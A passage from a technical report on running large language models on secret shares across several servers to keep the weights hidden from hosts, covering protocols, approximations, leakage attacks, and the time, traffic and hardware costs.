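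For the multiplication of 7 by 3, say that the dealer draws 20 and 50. Their product is 1,000, or 232 modulo 256. The dealer sends each server its shares of 20, 50 and 232. The servers then reveal two differences to each other: 7 − 20, which is 243 modulo 256, and 3 − 50, which is 209. These say nothing about 7 and 3 to anyone who does not know the 20 and the 50. The product is

232 + 243 × 50 + 209 × 20 + 243 × 209 = 67,349,

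which is 21 modulo 256. The servers can do this sum on shares without further messages, because they only have to multiply the shared 50 and 20 by numbers that both of them know.

With two clouds and a dealer, the clouds can still recover the weights by colluding, since they hold both shares. The method also works with three clouds that hold one share each, and then a thief needs all three shares. If A holds 100 and B holds 200, their shares add up to 44 modulo 256. The missing share could be any of the 256 possible numbers, so the weight could be too.

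| Arrangement | What a thief needs | Odds with independent breaches | Odds with a 0.05 common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host with readable weights | That host | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| Three clouds with two shares each | Any two clouds | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| Four clouds with three shares each | Any two clouds | 0.052 | 0.100 |
| Two clouds and a server run by the owner | Both clouds | 0.010 | 0.060 |
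| Three clouds with one share each | All three clouds | 0.001 | 0.051 |

The table assumes that nobody breaches the owner's own machines. Requiring all three shares makes theft 28 times less likely if breaches are independent, but only 1.5 times less likely once the common cause is included. This requirement is worthwhile mainly when the owner fears that two hosts will collude and has already dealt with shared software and the other links between hosts.

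With a dealer, no server holds both factors of a cross-product such as 100 × 90, so every multiplication of two secrets uses up a fresh triple. To prepare the triples for one of the model's matrix multiplications, the dealer has to do a multiplication of the same size, though it can do this ahead of time and in large batches. Some systems also prepare their comparisons and similar steps in advance. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, note that the keys for these steps cannot be reused, and that making and distributing them accounts for most of the overhead in such systems. According to Dong and colleagues, one such system, SIGMA, needs hundreds of gigabytes of keys for each query. Without a dealer, the clouds would have to produce this material among themselves with slower public-key methods.

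The dealer is also a new target. Anyone who has both the 20 and the 243 can add them to get the weight, so a thief who breaches the dealer and any one cloud gets the model. The machine that splits the weights can work offline, but a dealer has to keep delivering new material for as long as the model is in service.

### Refreshing the shares

The servers can carry out the periodic re-splitting described earlier, called share refresh, without rebuilding any weight. They agree on a fresh random seed, expand it into three numbers per weight that add up to zero modulo 256, and add one number to each share. Suppose the numbers for the weight 7 are 33, 180 and 43, which add up to 256. The old shares 100, 200 and 219 become 133, 124 and 6, which add up to 263, or 7 modulo 256.

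Suppose a thief copied 219 and 100 from C before the refresh and copies 133 and 124 from A afterwards. Combining the old 219 and 100 with the new 124 gives the wrong weight, 187. The thief can see that the first share grew by 33, but not how much each of the others changed, so every value of the weight remains possible.

For the refresh to work, each server has to erase its old shares, including those in backups, or a later intruder will find both the old and new sets. The servers also need new encryption keys before they agree on the seed, because a thief who copied C's memory also has C's old keys. The intruder has to be gone before the refresh starts, since someone who still controls C during it sees the seed and can convert new shares back into old ones.

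The owner can avoid relying on the servers' keys by splitting the original model again and sending out new shares, but the machine that does the splitting then has to handle the full set of weights again.

Refreshing the shares helps more the longer the model is in service. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaching each host every year, and the model runs for three years. Without refreshes, the chance that the attacker collects shares from at least two of the three hosts is about 18%. A yearly refresh reduces it to about 8% and a monthly one to about 0.8%, provided every intruder loses access before the next refresh.

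World has done something similar on a live database. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that the project converted its stored iris data to a new form of secret sharing through a joint computation on the shares, so the data was never readable during the conversion.

### Systems with independent operators

World's iris matching is the best-documented case of a large multi-operator system. Bloemen and colleagues designed it for three servers, assuming that at most one is corrupt. With eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs per server, it made 4.29 billion iris-code comparisons per second.

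Its operators were not independent at first. At the time of the 2024 audit, Worldcoin (now World) and Tools for Humanity, which had ordered the audit, ran two of the three servers. The project planned to have an independent operator run the third under contract but had not yet chosen one. Since two servers were enough to rebuild the data, Least Authority recommended reducing the number of related operators or adding independent ones.

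By May 2025 World had handed the servers to outside organisations. Crowdfund Insider lists the operators as the engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, the Korean research university KAIST and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* confirms that neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity operates a server. World also set up a governance board to oversee software updates and decide who else may run a server. The board is to include outside experts.

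These operators have different owners, staff and governments, but every server is the same type of machine, rented from Amazon. Least Authority had already called the reliance on Amazon a single point of trust. The arrangement can keep iris data from World, but a company that wanted to hide its weights from cloud operators would gain little from copying it, because Amazon would host all the shares.

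This choice is partly about speed. Bloemen and colleagues expected the servers to need fast links within one data centre, since distance slows every round of communication. Huang and colleagues treat long-distance links as the realistic case, because it is hard to guarantee that servers sharing a site and a provider will not collude. The Next Web (2026) reports that the newer TACEO Network, from the company that helped to build World's system, has servers in the United States, Europe and Asia. TACEO stresses that no single operator can see the data, but a model owner considering such a network should also ask how many operators could see it by working together.

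Bio-IT World's *‘Secret Shares’ of Patient Health Data Enable Secure Multiparty Research* (2024) describes a medical research project in which partners in Italy and Germany contributed patient data and ran their own servers. The project used at least three servers, configured so that even two colluding partners could not read the third one's data. Each partner had a direct interest in keeping the system secure because it was protecting its own patients' records. Cloud companies that host someone else's model have no data of their own to protect in the computation, so the model owner has to create that interest through contracts, audits and the choice of hosts.

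## Splitting a model and generating text from the shares

The owner splits a model once for each version of its weights, and the servers repeat the same steps for every token they generate. PUMA, the system that ran LLaMA-7B on three servers, covers every step from loading the weights to returning the answer.

### Converting and loading the weights

The owner starts with a readable copy of the weights on a machine it trusts, and takes four steps:

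1. Convert every weight to a whole number. Dong and colleagues use 64-bit numbers in which 18 bits hold the fraction, so a weight w becomes w × 2^18, rounded to the nearest whole number, modulo 2^64. The weight 0.0137 becomes 3,591, and −0.0137 becomes 2^64 − 3,591.
2. Split each whole number into three random shares that add up to it modulo 2^64.
3. Send each host its two shares of every weight, along with the program that lists the model's operations.
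4. Run a few test prompts, then delete the working copy, the shares and any seed that generated them.

Rounding changes a weight by at most 0.000002. LLaMA-7B normally takes up about 14 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, but each host needs about 112 gigabytes because it stores two eight-byte shares per weight.

PUMA takes an ordinary program for the model, written for the machine-learning library JAX, and replaces the functions that are slow on shares with approximations, so the owner does not have to rewrite the model. Some other systems change the model itself. MPCFormer, for example, uses a simpler kind of normalisation. When Dong and colleagues made this change to the language model BERT without retraining it, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, about what guessing would score.

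### From token to vector

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA-7B), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

The starting vector comes from a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. An ordinary program reads the row it needs, but a server that holds only shares cannot determine which row that is. PUMA's servers therefore compare the shared token number with every token number in the vocabulary, which gives them shares of a list of bits that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's position. They multiply each row by its bit and add up the results. With a three-token vocabulary and the bits 0, 1, 0, the sum is row 2.

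The client could prepare the list of bits itself, which would save the servers thousands of comparisons. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) does this in a two-server system that predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins. But a dishonest client could send something other than a single 1 and zeros, and feed the model vectors that no text would produce. An owner worried about customers probing the model has a reason to leave this step to the servers.

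### Weight products and truncation

Next, the servers multiply the vector by weight matrices. Each output is a dot product, a long sum of products, so each server sends only one masked number per output.

The weight and the input each carry a factor of 2^18, so their product carries a factor of 2^36. The servers have to divide the result by 2^18 to restore the original scale before the next multiplication, a step called truncation. Tan and colleagues apply it once to each finished dot product rather than to every term, so the work it takes also depends only on the number of outputs.

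The servers cannot truncate by dividing their own shares. For example, the weight 7 from earlier has shares 100, 200 and 219 modulo 256. Dividing each share by 4 and dropping the remainder gives 25, 50 and 54, which add up to 129 instead of 1. The error arises because the original shares add up to 519, which is 7 plus 512. The 512 disappears modulo 256, but dividing it by 4 leaves 128, which does not.

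A number is easier to truncate when it has only two parts. Server B holds both 200 and 219, which add up to 163 modulo 256, so the weight can be treated as two parts, 100 and 163. Server A divides 100 by 4 to get 25. Server B negates 163 to get 93, divides that by 4 to get 23, and negates the result. The total is 25 − 23 = 2, the closest whole number to 7/4. Pentyala and colleagues use this method with their two servers. Three servers must also convert the result back to replicated shares, and the truncation protocol in CryptGPU takes two rounds.

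The answer can be off by one in the last place, which is about 0.000004 in PUMA. Very rarely, it is completely wrong, which matters in a model with billions of weights.

### Attention and the cache of earlier tokens

In the attention block, the servers multiply each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. They take the dot product of the new token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the servers use these numbers to form a weighted sum of the values.

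Keys and values do not change once computed, so language models normally cache them. Each of the three servers can store its shares of the cache without sending any messages. In PUMA's LLaMA-7B test, however, generating a second token after an eight-token prompt slightly more than doubled the total traffic, which suggests that the servers processed the whole text again.

Softmax is much harder on shares than the dot products around it. For scores x_1 to x_n with maximum m, it computes

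softmax(x)_j = e^(x_j − m) / (e^(x_1 − m) + … + e^(x_n − m)).

Subtracting the maximum score keeps every exponential between 0 and 1. The servers find the maximum by comparing the scores in pairs, then comparing the larger score from each pair, and so on until one remains, which takes six levels for 64 scores.

Comparing two numbers means checking whether their difference is negative, which can't be determined from one server's shares. Server A holds 100 and 200 whether the missing share is 219 and the secret is 7, or the missing share is 205 and the secret is −7 (249 modulo 256). The sign depends on how digits carry when the shares are added. Tan and colleagues have the servers treat their shares as strings of bits and run an addition circuit on them. Pentyala and colleagues note that a simple circuit handles the bits one at a time, which takes about as many rounds as there are bits, while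 faster circuits use fewer rounds but send more data.

For the exponential, PUMA relies on the approximation

e^x ≈ (1 + x/32)^32,

which the servers compute by squaring five times in a row. For x = −1 it gives 0.362, and the true value is 0.368. Below −14, where the exponential is too small for 18 fractional bits, the servers replace the result with 0. They then add up the exponentials, compute one reciprocal of the total and multiply every exponential by it. Dong and colleagues found this much cheaper than a separate division for each score.

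Such functions need many rounds because some of their steps, like the five squarings, must happen in sequence. After each squaring, a server holds only one share of the result and must wait for its neighbour's message before it can square again. Adding more terms to a dot product doesn't add rounds, because no term depends on another. *FuseFSS* likewise describes secret sharing as well suited to large linear layers but less well suited to rescaling, activations, exponentials, reciprocals and normalisation.

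### Normalisation

Each block starts by normalising its input, so that numbers don't grow or shrink too much from layer to layer. LLaMA divides the vector by the square root of its average squared value. The squares and their sum are cheap, but the servers also need 1/√s for a shared number s. A standard method starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with

y × (3 − s × y²) / 2.

For s = 4, the correct answer is 0.5. A guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472 after one repetition and 0.498 after two. Each repetition takes several multiplications in sequence.

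The method needs a reasonable starting guess, but the servers cannot look at s to choose one. If s is 0.0001, the answer is 100, but each repetition multiplies the guess by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 from 0.4 takes at least 14 repetitions. If s is 1,000, the first repetition turns 0.4 into −31.4, and the method never converges. Both values of s are realistic, since Zhao and Fang (2026) found in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* that the inputs to normalisation in Llama2-7B range from about 0.00001 to 1,000.

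Zhao and Fang traced the extreme values to a few special tokens, such as the full stop, the line break and the start-of-text marker. The extremes appear mainly where such a token first occurs. They therefore put these tokens in front of every prompt and keep their keys and values in the cache, so that the remaining tokens stay in a narrow range and two repetitions are enough.

The same change simplifies softmax. More than 90 percent of the maxima fall at a few predictable positions, so the servers need to compare only the scores there. They may miss the true maximum, but softmax gives the same result whichever number they subtract from the scores, as long as the exponentials stay in range.

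### Activation functions: polynomials or tables

The feed-forward block applies an activation function to each number separately between its multiplications by weight matrices. LLaMA uses SiLU, defined as x / (1 + e^(−x)), which is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. PUMA replaces SiLU with a piecewise function made of four simpler pieces.

| Input | What the servers compute |
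|---|---|
| x below −8 | 0 |
| x from −8 to −4 | −0.00555x² − 0.08198x − 0.30675 |
| x from −4 to 4 | 0.000274x⁶ − 0.01111x⁴ + 0.22814x² + 0.5x + 0.00851 |
| x above 4 | x |

The 2025 article on PUMA prints the coefficients of both polynomials in reverse order, which would give 9.4 at x = 2. The order above gives 1.761, and the true value is 1.762. Between −4 and 4, the approximation stays within about 0.01 of SiLU. The largest error is just above 4, where PUMA returns roughly 4 and SiLU is 3.93.

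No server knows which piece applies. The servers compare x with −8, −4 and 4 to get shared bits, compute both polynomials, multiply each piece by the bit for its range and add up the results. For x = 100, x⁶ is too large for 64-bit arithmetic and wraps around to a meaningless number, but the servers multiply it by 0, so it doesn't affect the sum.

A lookup table avoids polynomials. The servers store the function's values in advance and fetch the one they need. Every fetch has to involve the whole table, because reading a single entry would reveal the input. The table therefore has to be small. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mosformer* that a table of reciprocals for every 32-bit number would have 2^32 entries, more than four billion.

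The servers shrink the table by scaling the input first. To find 1/12, for example, they can divide 12 by 16 to get 0.75, look up 1/0.75 = 1.333, and divide by 16 again to get 0.083. The table only has to cover numbers from 0.5 to 1, which takes 2,048 entries at 12 fractional bits.

PUMA's approach needs no special keys, but it requires a new polynomial for each function and a check that the model tolerates the polynomial's errors. Lookup tables can be more accurate and need fewer rounds, but in Cheng and colleagues' system the servers have to prepare keys for every lookup in advance. That system also withstands a malicious server, and each comparison takes 18 rounds, whatever the length of the numbers.

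### Choosing and returning the next token

After the last layer, the servers multiply the final vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. To find the highest score, they run the same kind of knockout comparison as in softmax, carrying the token numbers along with the scores. This takes 15 levels for LLaMA's 32,000 tokens. The winning token number stays in shares, so the servers can feed it straight back into the embedding step to start the next token.

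Alternatively, the servers can send the client shares of all the scores and let it choose the next token. This avoids the comparisons, but the servers have to wait for the client after every token. It also affects how much the client can learn about the model.

At the end, each server sends its shares of the chosen tokens to the client, which adds them up and converts the token numbers to text.

### How close PUMA comes to the original model

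Dong and colleagues measured LLaMA-7B's perplexity on 50 passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A value of 14.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14.5 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 14.593 for the ordinary model and 14.528 for the model on shares. This difference is probably chance, since it is small for a sample of 50 passages and approximations don't improve a model.

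Dong and colleagues also prompted both versions to name the largest animal. With the same random settings, both gave the blue whale as the answer and continued identically for more than 20 tokens. On three sizes of the older model GPT-2, the two versions' perplexities differed by at most 0.02.

This is good evidence that the approximations work for LLaMA-7B over short texts, but weaker evidence that they work for answers thousands of tokens long, where small errors have more chances to change a word. 64 bits don't automatically suit every model either. Dong and colleagues used 128-bit numbers with 26 fractional bits for a translation model and an image-captioning model.

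### Why the servers cannot reveal intermediate values

Most of the rounds come from softmax, normalisation and activations. Letting one server see the numbers between the weight products would reduce the rounds, because it could compute these functions in the ordinary way and split the results into shares again. But the server could also work out the weights from those numbers, even though the weights themselves would stay in shares throughout.

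Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs:

y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂
y₂ = c·x₁ + e·x₂

The server can work out the four weights a, b, c and e from two pairs of inputs and outputs, even though it sees only its own shares of the weights. The inputs (1, 1) produce the outputs (5, 2), and the inputs (1, 2) produce (8, 1). Then a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 8, so b is 3 and a is 2. Likewise, c + e = 2 and c + 2e = 1, so e is −1 and c is 3.

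The two inputs have to be linearly independent. If the second had been (2, 2), its outputs would have been double the earlier ones and given the server no new information. In general, the server can recover a d-by-d matrix W from d linearly independent inputs and their outputs. If the inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the outputs are the rows of Y, then Y = XW, so W = X⁻¹Y. Rounding makes the outputs slightly inexact, but the server can use a few more inputs and find the W that fits best.

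Each token that passes through the model gives one input vector and one output vector for every matrix in every layer. The widest matrices in LLaMA-7B take input vectors with 11,008 entries, so a host could recover nearly the whole model from a little over 11,000 suitably varied tokens. Ordinary customers would send that many in a few long prompts.

Shuffling the numbers before revealing them does not solve the problem. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack that lines up shuffled vectors from different queries and then solves the same equations. The rows and columns of the recovered matrices are shuffled, but the copied model still works if neighbouring layers use matching orders. An earlier attack, *SEEK* (2022), also turned a secure inference system into linear equations, by shifting the values inside the network.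 The servers can therefore safely reveal a number only if a fresh random mask covers it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models replace each feed-forward block with a set of smaller networks called experts. For every token, a small router scores each expert and picks the few with the highest scores. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, for example, uses 4 of the 32 experts in each layer. Such mixture-of-experts models do much less work per token than their size suggests, because they skip the other experts.

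The servers could do the same if they revealed which experts the router picked, but those picks disclose a lot about the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to guess the tokens using only the experts that gpt-oss-20b picked. It recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages. They estimate that a token's picks across all 24 layers contain up to 206 bits of information, while 18 bits are enough to identify any token in the vocabulary.

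The decoder needs examples of text paired with the experts used. A host could collect these by opening a customer account and sending its own text. The attack would directly harm other customers, but the picks also reveal something about the weights, because each one shows which experts scored highest on a known prompt. With enough prompts, a host might approximate the router, though it would learn far less from each pick than from a revealed vector.

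The simplest way to hide which experts the router selects is to run every expert and keep only the selected experts' results. For gpt-oss-20b, this would take eight times as much expert computation. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the experts' weights with an encrypted list of bits, so that only the chosen expert's weights remain, and then runs that one expert. In the paper's tests, a model 63 times larger took only 15.2 times as long. But in SecMoE a single server holds all the weights in readable form, and the method hides the choice from that server to protect the client.

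Replicated shares also let the servers use secret bits to select an expert within a dot product. Suppose two experts have the weights 7 and 4, the input is 3 and the router picks the expert with the 7. The servers multiply the input by the secret bits 1 and 0, which gives 3 and 0, and then compute 7 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 21. Because this is a single dot product, it takes one message per output however many experts there are. The servers still multiply by every expert's weights, but they apply the resource-intensive activation function only to the chosen expert. If the router picks four experts, the servers repeat the procedure four times, which adds local arithmetic but still avoids running the activation function for all 32 experts.

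A design can also reveal which experts are used but hide which tokens go to them. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for genetic data, the servers know which expert each job is for, and padding can hide how many tokens the job contains. However, the client does the routing and holds all the weights outside the experts, so an owner who wants to keep the model secret from clients cannot use it.

*SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) applies hidden routing to whole models. Two servers choose between smaller and larger models for each request, keep the choice in shares and fetch the chosen model without learning which it is. Experts in a layer normally have the same size, so their computations look alike, but models of different sizes have different computations, and a host could probably identify the choice from the number of layers or the running time.

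### 64-bit arithmetic on GPUs

GPUs run AI models quickly largely because they have circuits that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers. These circuits handle small whole numbers and floating-point numbers, which keep only the leading digits of a value. Shares are 64-bit whole numbers, and Pentyala and colleagues note that GPUs have no fast matrix multiplication for them.

Converting the shares to floating point does not work. Even a 64-bit floating-point number represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2^53, and almost every random 64-bit share is larger than that. The product of two shares can have 128 bits. The servers need the last 64 for arithmetic modulo 2^64, but floating point keeps only about the first 53.

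Tan and colleagues solved this in CryptGPU by cutting each number into smaller blocks. The idea is easier to see with decimal numbers. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 modulo 10,000, cut them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

- 34 × 78 = 2,652,
- (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 = 284,000,
- 12 × 56 × 10,000 is a multiple of 10,000, so it counts as 0.

The total is 286,652, or 6,652 modulo 10,000, which is correct, and no single multiplication involved more than two digits per number.

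CryptGPU cuts each 64-bit number into four 16-bit blocks. Of the 16 possible block products, six are multiples of 2^64 and can be ignored, so the GPU does ten floating-point matrix multiplications instead of one. A product of two 16-bit blocks has at most 32 bits, so the GPU can add about a million of them before the sum loses precision. Three 22-bit blocks would need fewer multiplications, but each product could have 44 bits, and a sum of 256 products could lose precision.

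Later systems use their own GPU routines for integers. *Spin* (2024) reports that the integer routines in a system called Piranha outperformed CryptGPU's method, and it has its own versions for 64-bit and 128-bit integers. These routines run on the GPU's general-purpose cores. *CipherGenome* goes back to splitting numbers into blocks, but uses the circuits for 8-bit integers to get exact products modulo 2^48. For 64-bit shares, 8-bit blocks would require 36 multiplications, so the method saves time only if those circuits are fast enough to make up for the extra work.

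GPUs speed up multiplication by the weights, but they do not shorten the wait for messages between servers. As multiplication gets faster, comparisons and other functions that need many rounds of communication take up a larger part of the total time.

### How errors show

The operators of the three servers can't inspect the numbers inside the computation, as an engineer could when an ordinary program fails. If a number is incorrect, none of them can see it, and the computation continues. Checks against malicious servers don't catch the error either, because every server has followed the protocol. The owner has to recognise the fault from the model's answers.

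Overflow occurs when a value is too large for its 64 bits. Before truncation, 36 of those bits hold the fraction, so a result above about 134 million wraps around and becomes negative. Squaring a single value of 12,000 during normalisation is enough to cause this. The model will probably produce sudden nonsense on certain prompts, and the same prompts will fail every time. The remedies are to use longer numbers, as in Dong and colleagues' 128-bit tests, or to control extreme values, as in Zhao and Fang's system.

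Truncation can produce similar nonsense at random. In the two-part method, suppose the shares of 7 are 3 and 4 instead of 100 and 163. Dividing by 4 as before gives 0 and −63, which add up to 193 modulo 256 instead of about 2. This happens whenever the first part is smaller than the secret, or 7 times in 256 here. With PUMA's number format, the chance would be one in 268 million for a product equal to 1, but a model of LLaMA-7B's size truncates more than a million results per token. Because the shares are random, the same prompt will usually work on a second attempt, which distinguishes this fault from overflow. Using longer numbers or a truncation protocol without this failure fixes the problem.

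Small errors from rounding and approximation accumulate as drift, which changes the scores slightly but affects the text only when two tokens are almost tied. The model on shares may then produce a different token from the original, and all the text after it can differ too, even if both answers are equally good. The owner should therefore give both versions the same fixed text and compare their scores at each position, as a perplexity test does.

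If the scores differ, the owner can run all three servers on its own machine with test prompts, rebuild the intermediate values and compare them with the original model layer by layer. It should do this before it deletes the working copy, because the same inspection on the live servers would expose the weights.

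## What it costs in time, traffic and money

An ordinary server running a large language model generates a token in tens of milliseconds. Three servers that compute on shares take seconds per token for a very small model and minutes for a medium-sized one. They also exchange so much data that network charges alone can exceed what companies charge for access to similar models.

### Measured speeds

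The best-known measurement for three equal servers is PUMA's test with LLaMA-7B. Dong and colleagues rented three machines from Alibaba Cloud, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, on a fast network with a delay under 0.2 milliseconds. Given a prompt of 8 tokens, the servers took 200 seconds and exchanged 1.79 gigabytes to produce one token. The paper's title gives a looser figure of "five minutes". A second token took another 164 seconds.

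The servers spent very little of this time waiting for the network. Even if each of the model's 32 layers took 500 rounds, the 16,000 rounds would take 2.4 seconds at 0.15 milliseconds each, and sending the traffic would take less than one second at 20 gigabits per second. The rest was work inside the machines, which had no GPUs. Faster hardware could therefore shorten PUMA's time greatly, as long as the servers stay close together.

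Cheng and colleagues compared three-server systems on a much smaller model, GPT-2 base, which has 124 million parameters. They ran their own system, Mosformer, on three 16-core machines and simulated a nearby and a distant network. They copied published figures for PUMA and for Ditto, a 2024 system that uses shorter numbers where the loss of precision does little harm. Neither paper reports the number of processor threads used, so small differences between the systems mean little. The times below are for one pass over 64 input tokens and exclude work done in advance.

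| System | Corrupt server it withstands | Near (5 gigabits per second, 0.4 ms) | Far (400 megabits per second, 40 ms) | Traffic after the prompt arrives | Traffic in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Semi-honest | 38.3 s | 358 s | 7.8 GB | None |
| Ditto | Semi-honest | 29.4 s | 233 s | 5.2 GB | None |
| Mosformer | Semi-honest | 5.7 s | 65 s | 0.45 GB | 20.2 GB |
| Mosformer | Malicious | 17.4 s | 175 s | 3.1 GB | 33.7 GB |

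Mosformer's nearly sevenfold speedup over PUMA excludes the offline phase, where it does much of its work before the prompt arrives. The servers have to prepare new keys for every pass. On the near network, this takes 33 seconds with semi-honest security, which brings the total to 38.7 seconds, about the same as PUMA's. On the far network, the preparation takes seven minutes and makes Mosformer slower than PUMA overall.

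Preparing keys in advance helps a service with quiet hours, when the servers can build up a stock. A busy service uses up its keys and then has to wait for new ones. Huang and colleagues estimated that the throughput of a two-server system running a small image-recognition network over a slow connection would fall from about 6 queries per second to 0.4 once the keys ran out.

With security against a malicious server, Mosformer takes about three times as long after the prompt arrives, or about twice as long including preparation.

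The fastest published systems use GPUs, two servers and a trusted dealer. *FuseFSS* reports a test of LLaMA-7B with 64 input tokens and one recent workstation GPU per server. FuseFSS took 8.9 seconds, and SIGMA, an earlier system of the same kind, took 10.9 on the same hardware. These times exclude the dealer's work and the effect of a slow network. FuseFSS used 134 gigabytes of keys for this one pass, and SIGMA used 146. Sending 134 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit connection takes 107 seconds, twelve times as long as the pass.

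### The largest models so far

Progress towards larger models has stalled. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026. The largest model any of them ran with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. SIGMA reached that size in 2024 with the help of its dealer, and no later system has passed it with an ordinary model.

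Two papers report larger models. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE reached 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the computation.

In 2023, PUMA ran a model with 7 billion parameters, the largest any three-server system had run. The ordinary models in the systems of 2025 and 2026 had at most about 8 billion. Das and colleagues still use PUMA's figure for three-server speed, which is 164 seconds per additional token, or about 22 tokens an hour.

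A comparison of 62 published systems found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs matched in everything that affects the result, such as the type of model, the security assumptions, the network and what the measurements include. A model owner choosing between two proposals should therefore ask for both to run the same model on the same network, with preparation included in the measurements. Only four of the 62 systems withstand a malicious server.

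### Where the time goes

Three terms make up the time for one token:

time = rounds × delay + traffic ÷ bandwidth + local computation.

The delay is the time one round of messages takes, however short the messages are. Traffic counts only the data one server sends, because network connections usually carry data in both directions at once. *FuseFSS* uses the same formula to project its results onto slower networks, but doubles the traffic to include received data. By that formula, a pass through BERT-base that took 1.15 seconds on the test machine would take 9.9 seconds with a 4-millisecond delay and a bandwidth of 400 megabytes per second.

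Papers often leave out the number of rounds, but two running times measured at the same bandwidth and different delays are enough to estimate it. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-2 with semi-honest security at 400 megabits per second, which took 23.3 seconds with a delay of 4 milliseconds and 65.5 seconds with a delay of 40 milliseconds. The extra 36 milliseconds per round added 42.2 seconds, so there were about 1,170 rounds, or 98 for each of GPT-2's 12 layers. The same calculation works for their tests with BERT-base, which also has 12 layers, and for Huang and colleagues' times for two-server systems.

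| System | Setting | Estimated rounds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer, semi-honest | 38 |
| Mosformer | Three servers, semi-honest | 98 to 100 |
| Mosformer | Three servers, malicious | 177 to 192 |
| Optimised version of CrypTen | Two servers, semi-honest | 211 |

Most of these rounds come from comparisons and other non-linear steps. A dealer-free system that uses 150 rounds per layer would thus be fairly efficient, and very efficient if it also withstood a malicious server.

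### An estimate for 70 billion parameters

No three-server system has run a model of this size, so the figures are estimates. They are for a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward width of 28,672, run with 150 rounds per layer. Groups of attention heads share their keys and values, as in many recent models, so a token's key and value have 1,024 numbers each.

**Memory.** The shares take up 1.12 terabytes on each server, compared with 140 gigabytes for the original model. Each server would need at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the shares, while two are barely enough for the original.

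The servers complete 80 × 150 = 12,000 rounds per token. At a delay of 0.5 milliseconds per round, they wait 6 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take 50 minutes. At 4 milliseconds, they wait 48 seconds per token, and the same answer would take 6 hours 40 minutes. At 40 milliseconds, they wait 480 seconds per token, and it would take 2.8 days.

Each server sends about 54 megabytes per token just for the results of multiplying by weights. These come to 83,968 numbers per layer, or 6.7 million over 80 layers, at 8 bytes each.

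The other steps add several times as much traffic as the weight products. In PUMA's tests, LLaMA-7B generated 0.91 gigabytes of traffic for a 4-token prompt and 1.79 for an 8-token prompt. That is about 225 megabytes per token, or about seven times the traffic for the weight products alone. At the same ratio, the larger model would generate 1.1 gigabytes per token, or 0.37 gigabytes per server. Scaling up Mosformer's online traffic for GPT-2 in the same way gives about half as much.

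Both figures come from short texts. With 64 attention heads and 1,000 earlier tokens, each new token requires 5.1 million attention scores, nearly as many numbers as multiplying by the weights produces. The servers have to apply softmax to every score, so each token takes noticeably more time and traffic in long conversations.

**Local computation** is the hardest term to estimate. A server with 15 modern GPUs could read all its shares from memory in a few hundredths of a second, but current software is much slower. In the *FuseFSS* test on BERT-base, local computation took 1.02 of the 1.15 seconds. The waiting times above are therefore minimums.

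Das and colleagues project 27 minutes and 21 gigabytes per token for a PUMA-style system running a model with 70 billion parameters, and 2.6 hours per token for one with 405 billion. Their time is longer than the 6 seconds of waiting mainly because they extrapolate from PUMA, which ran on processors without GPUs. Their traffic is higher partly because PUMA apparently processed all nine tokens, instead of only the newest one, to produce its second token.

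### Batching and speculative decoding

The servers can process many requests in the same rounds, because one message can carry numbers for many users. Huang and colleagues found that raising the batch from 1 to 128 requests increased BERT-base's throughput 51-fold for two servers with a 70-millisecond round trip. Across their models, a single request took 35 to 424 times longer on the far network than on the near one, but large batches reduced the difference to 1.3 to 5.6 times.

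For the 70-billion-parameter model, assume a connection of 10 gigabits per second and 0.37 gigabytes of traffic per token from each server. Leaving out local computation, the estimates are:

| Delay | One request: time per token | 128 requests: time per token for each user | 128 requests: total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 6.3 s | 44 s | 2.9 |
| 4 ms | 48 s | 86 s | 1.5 |
| 40 ms | 480 s | 518 s | 0.25 |

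Batching makes better use of the machines but never shortens the wait for any one user. On the near network, batching 128 users makes the wait seven times longer because their traffic shares the same connection. Each server also stores 2.6 megabytes of keys and values per token, so 128 conversations of 1,000 tokens need another 336 gigabytes of memory on each server.

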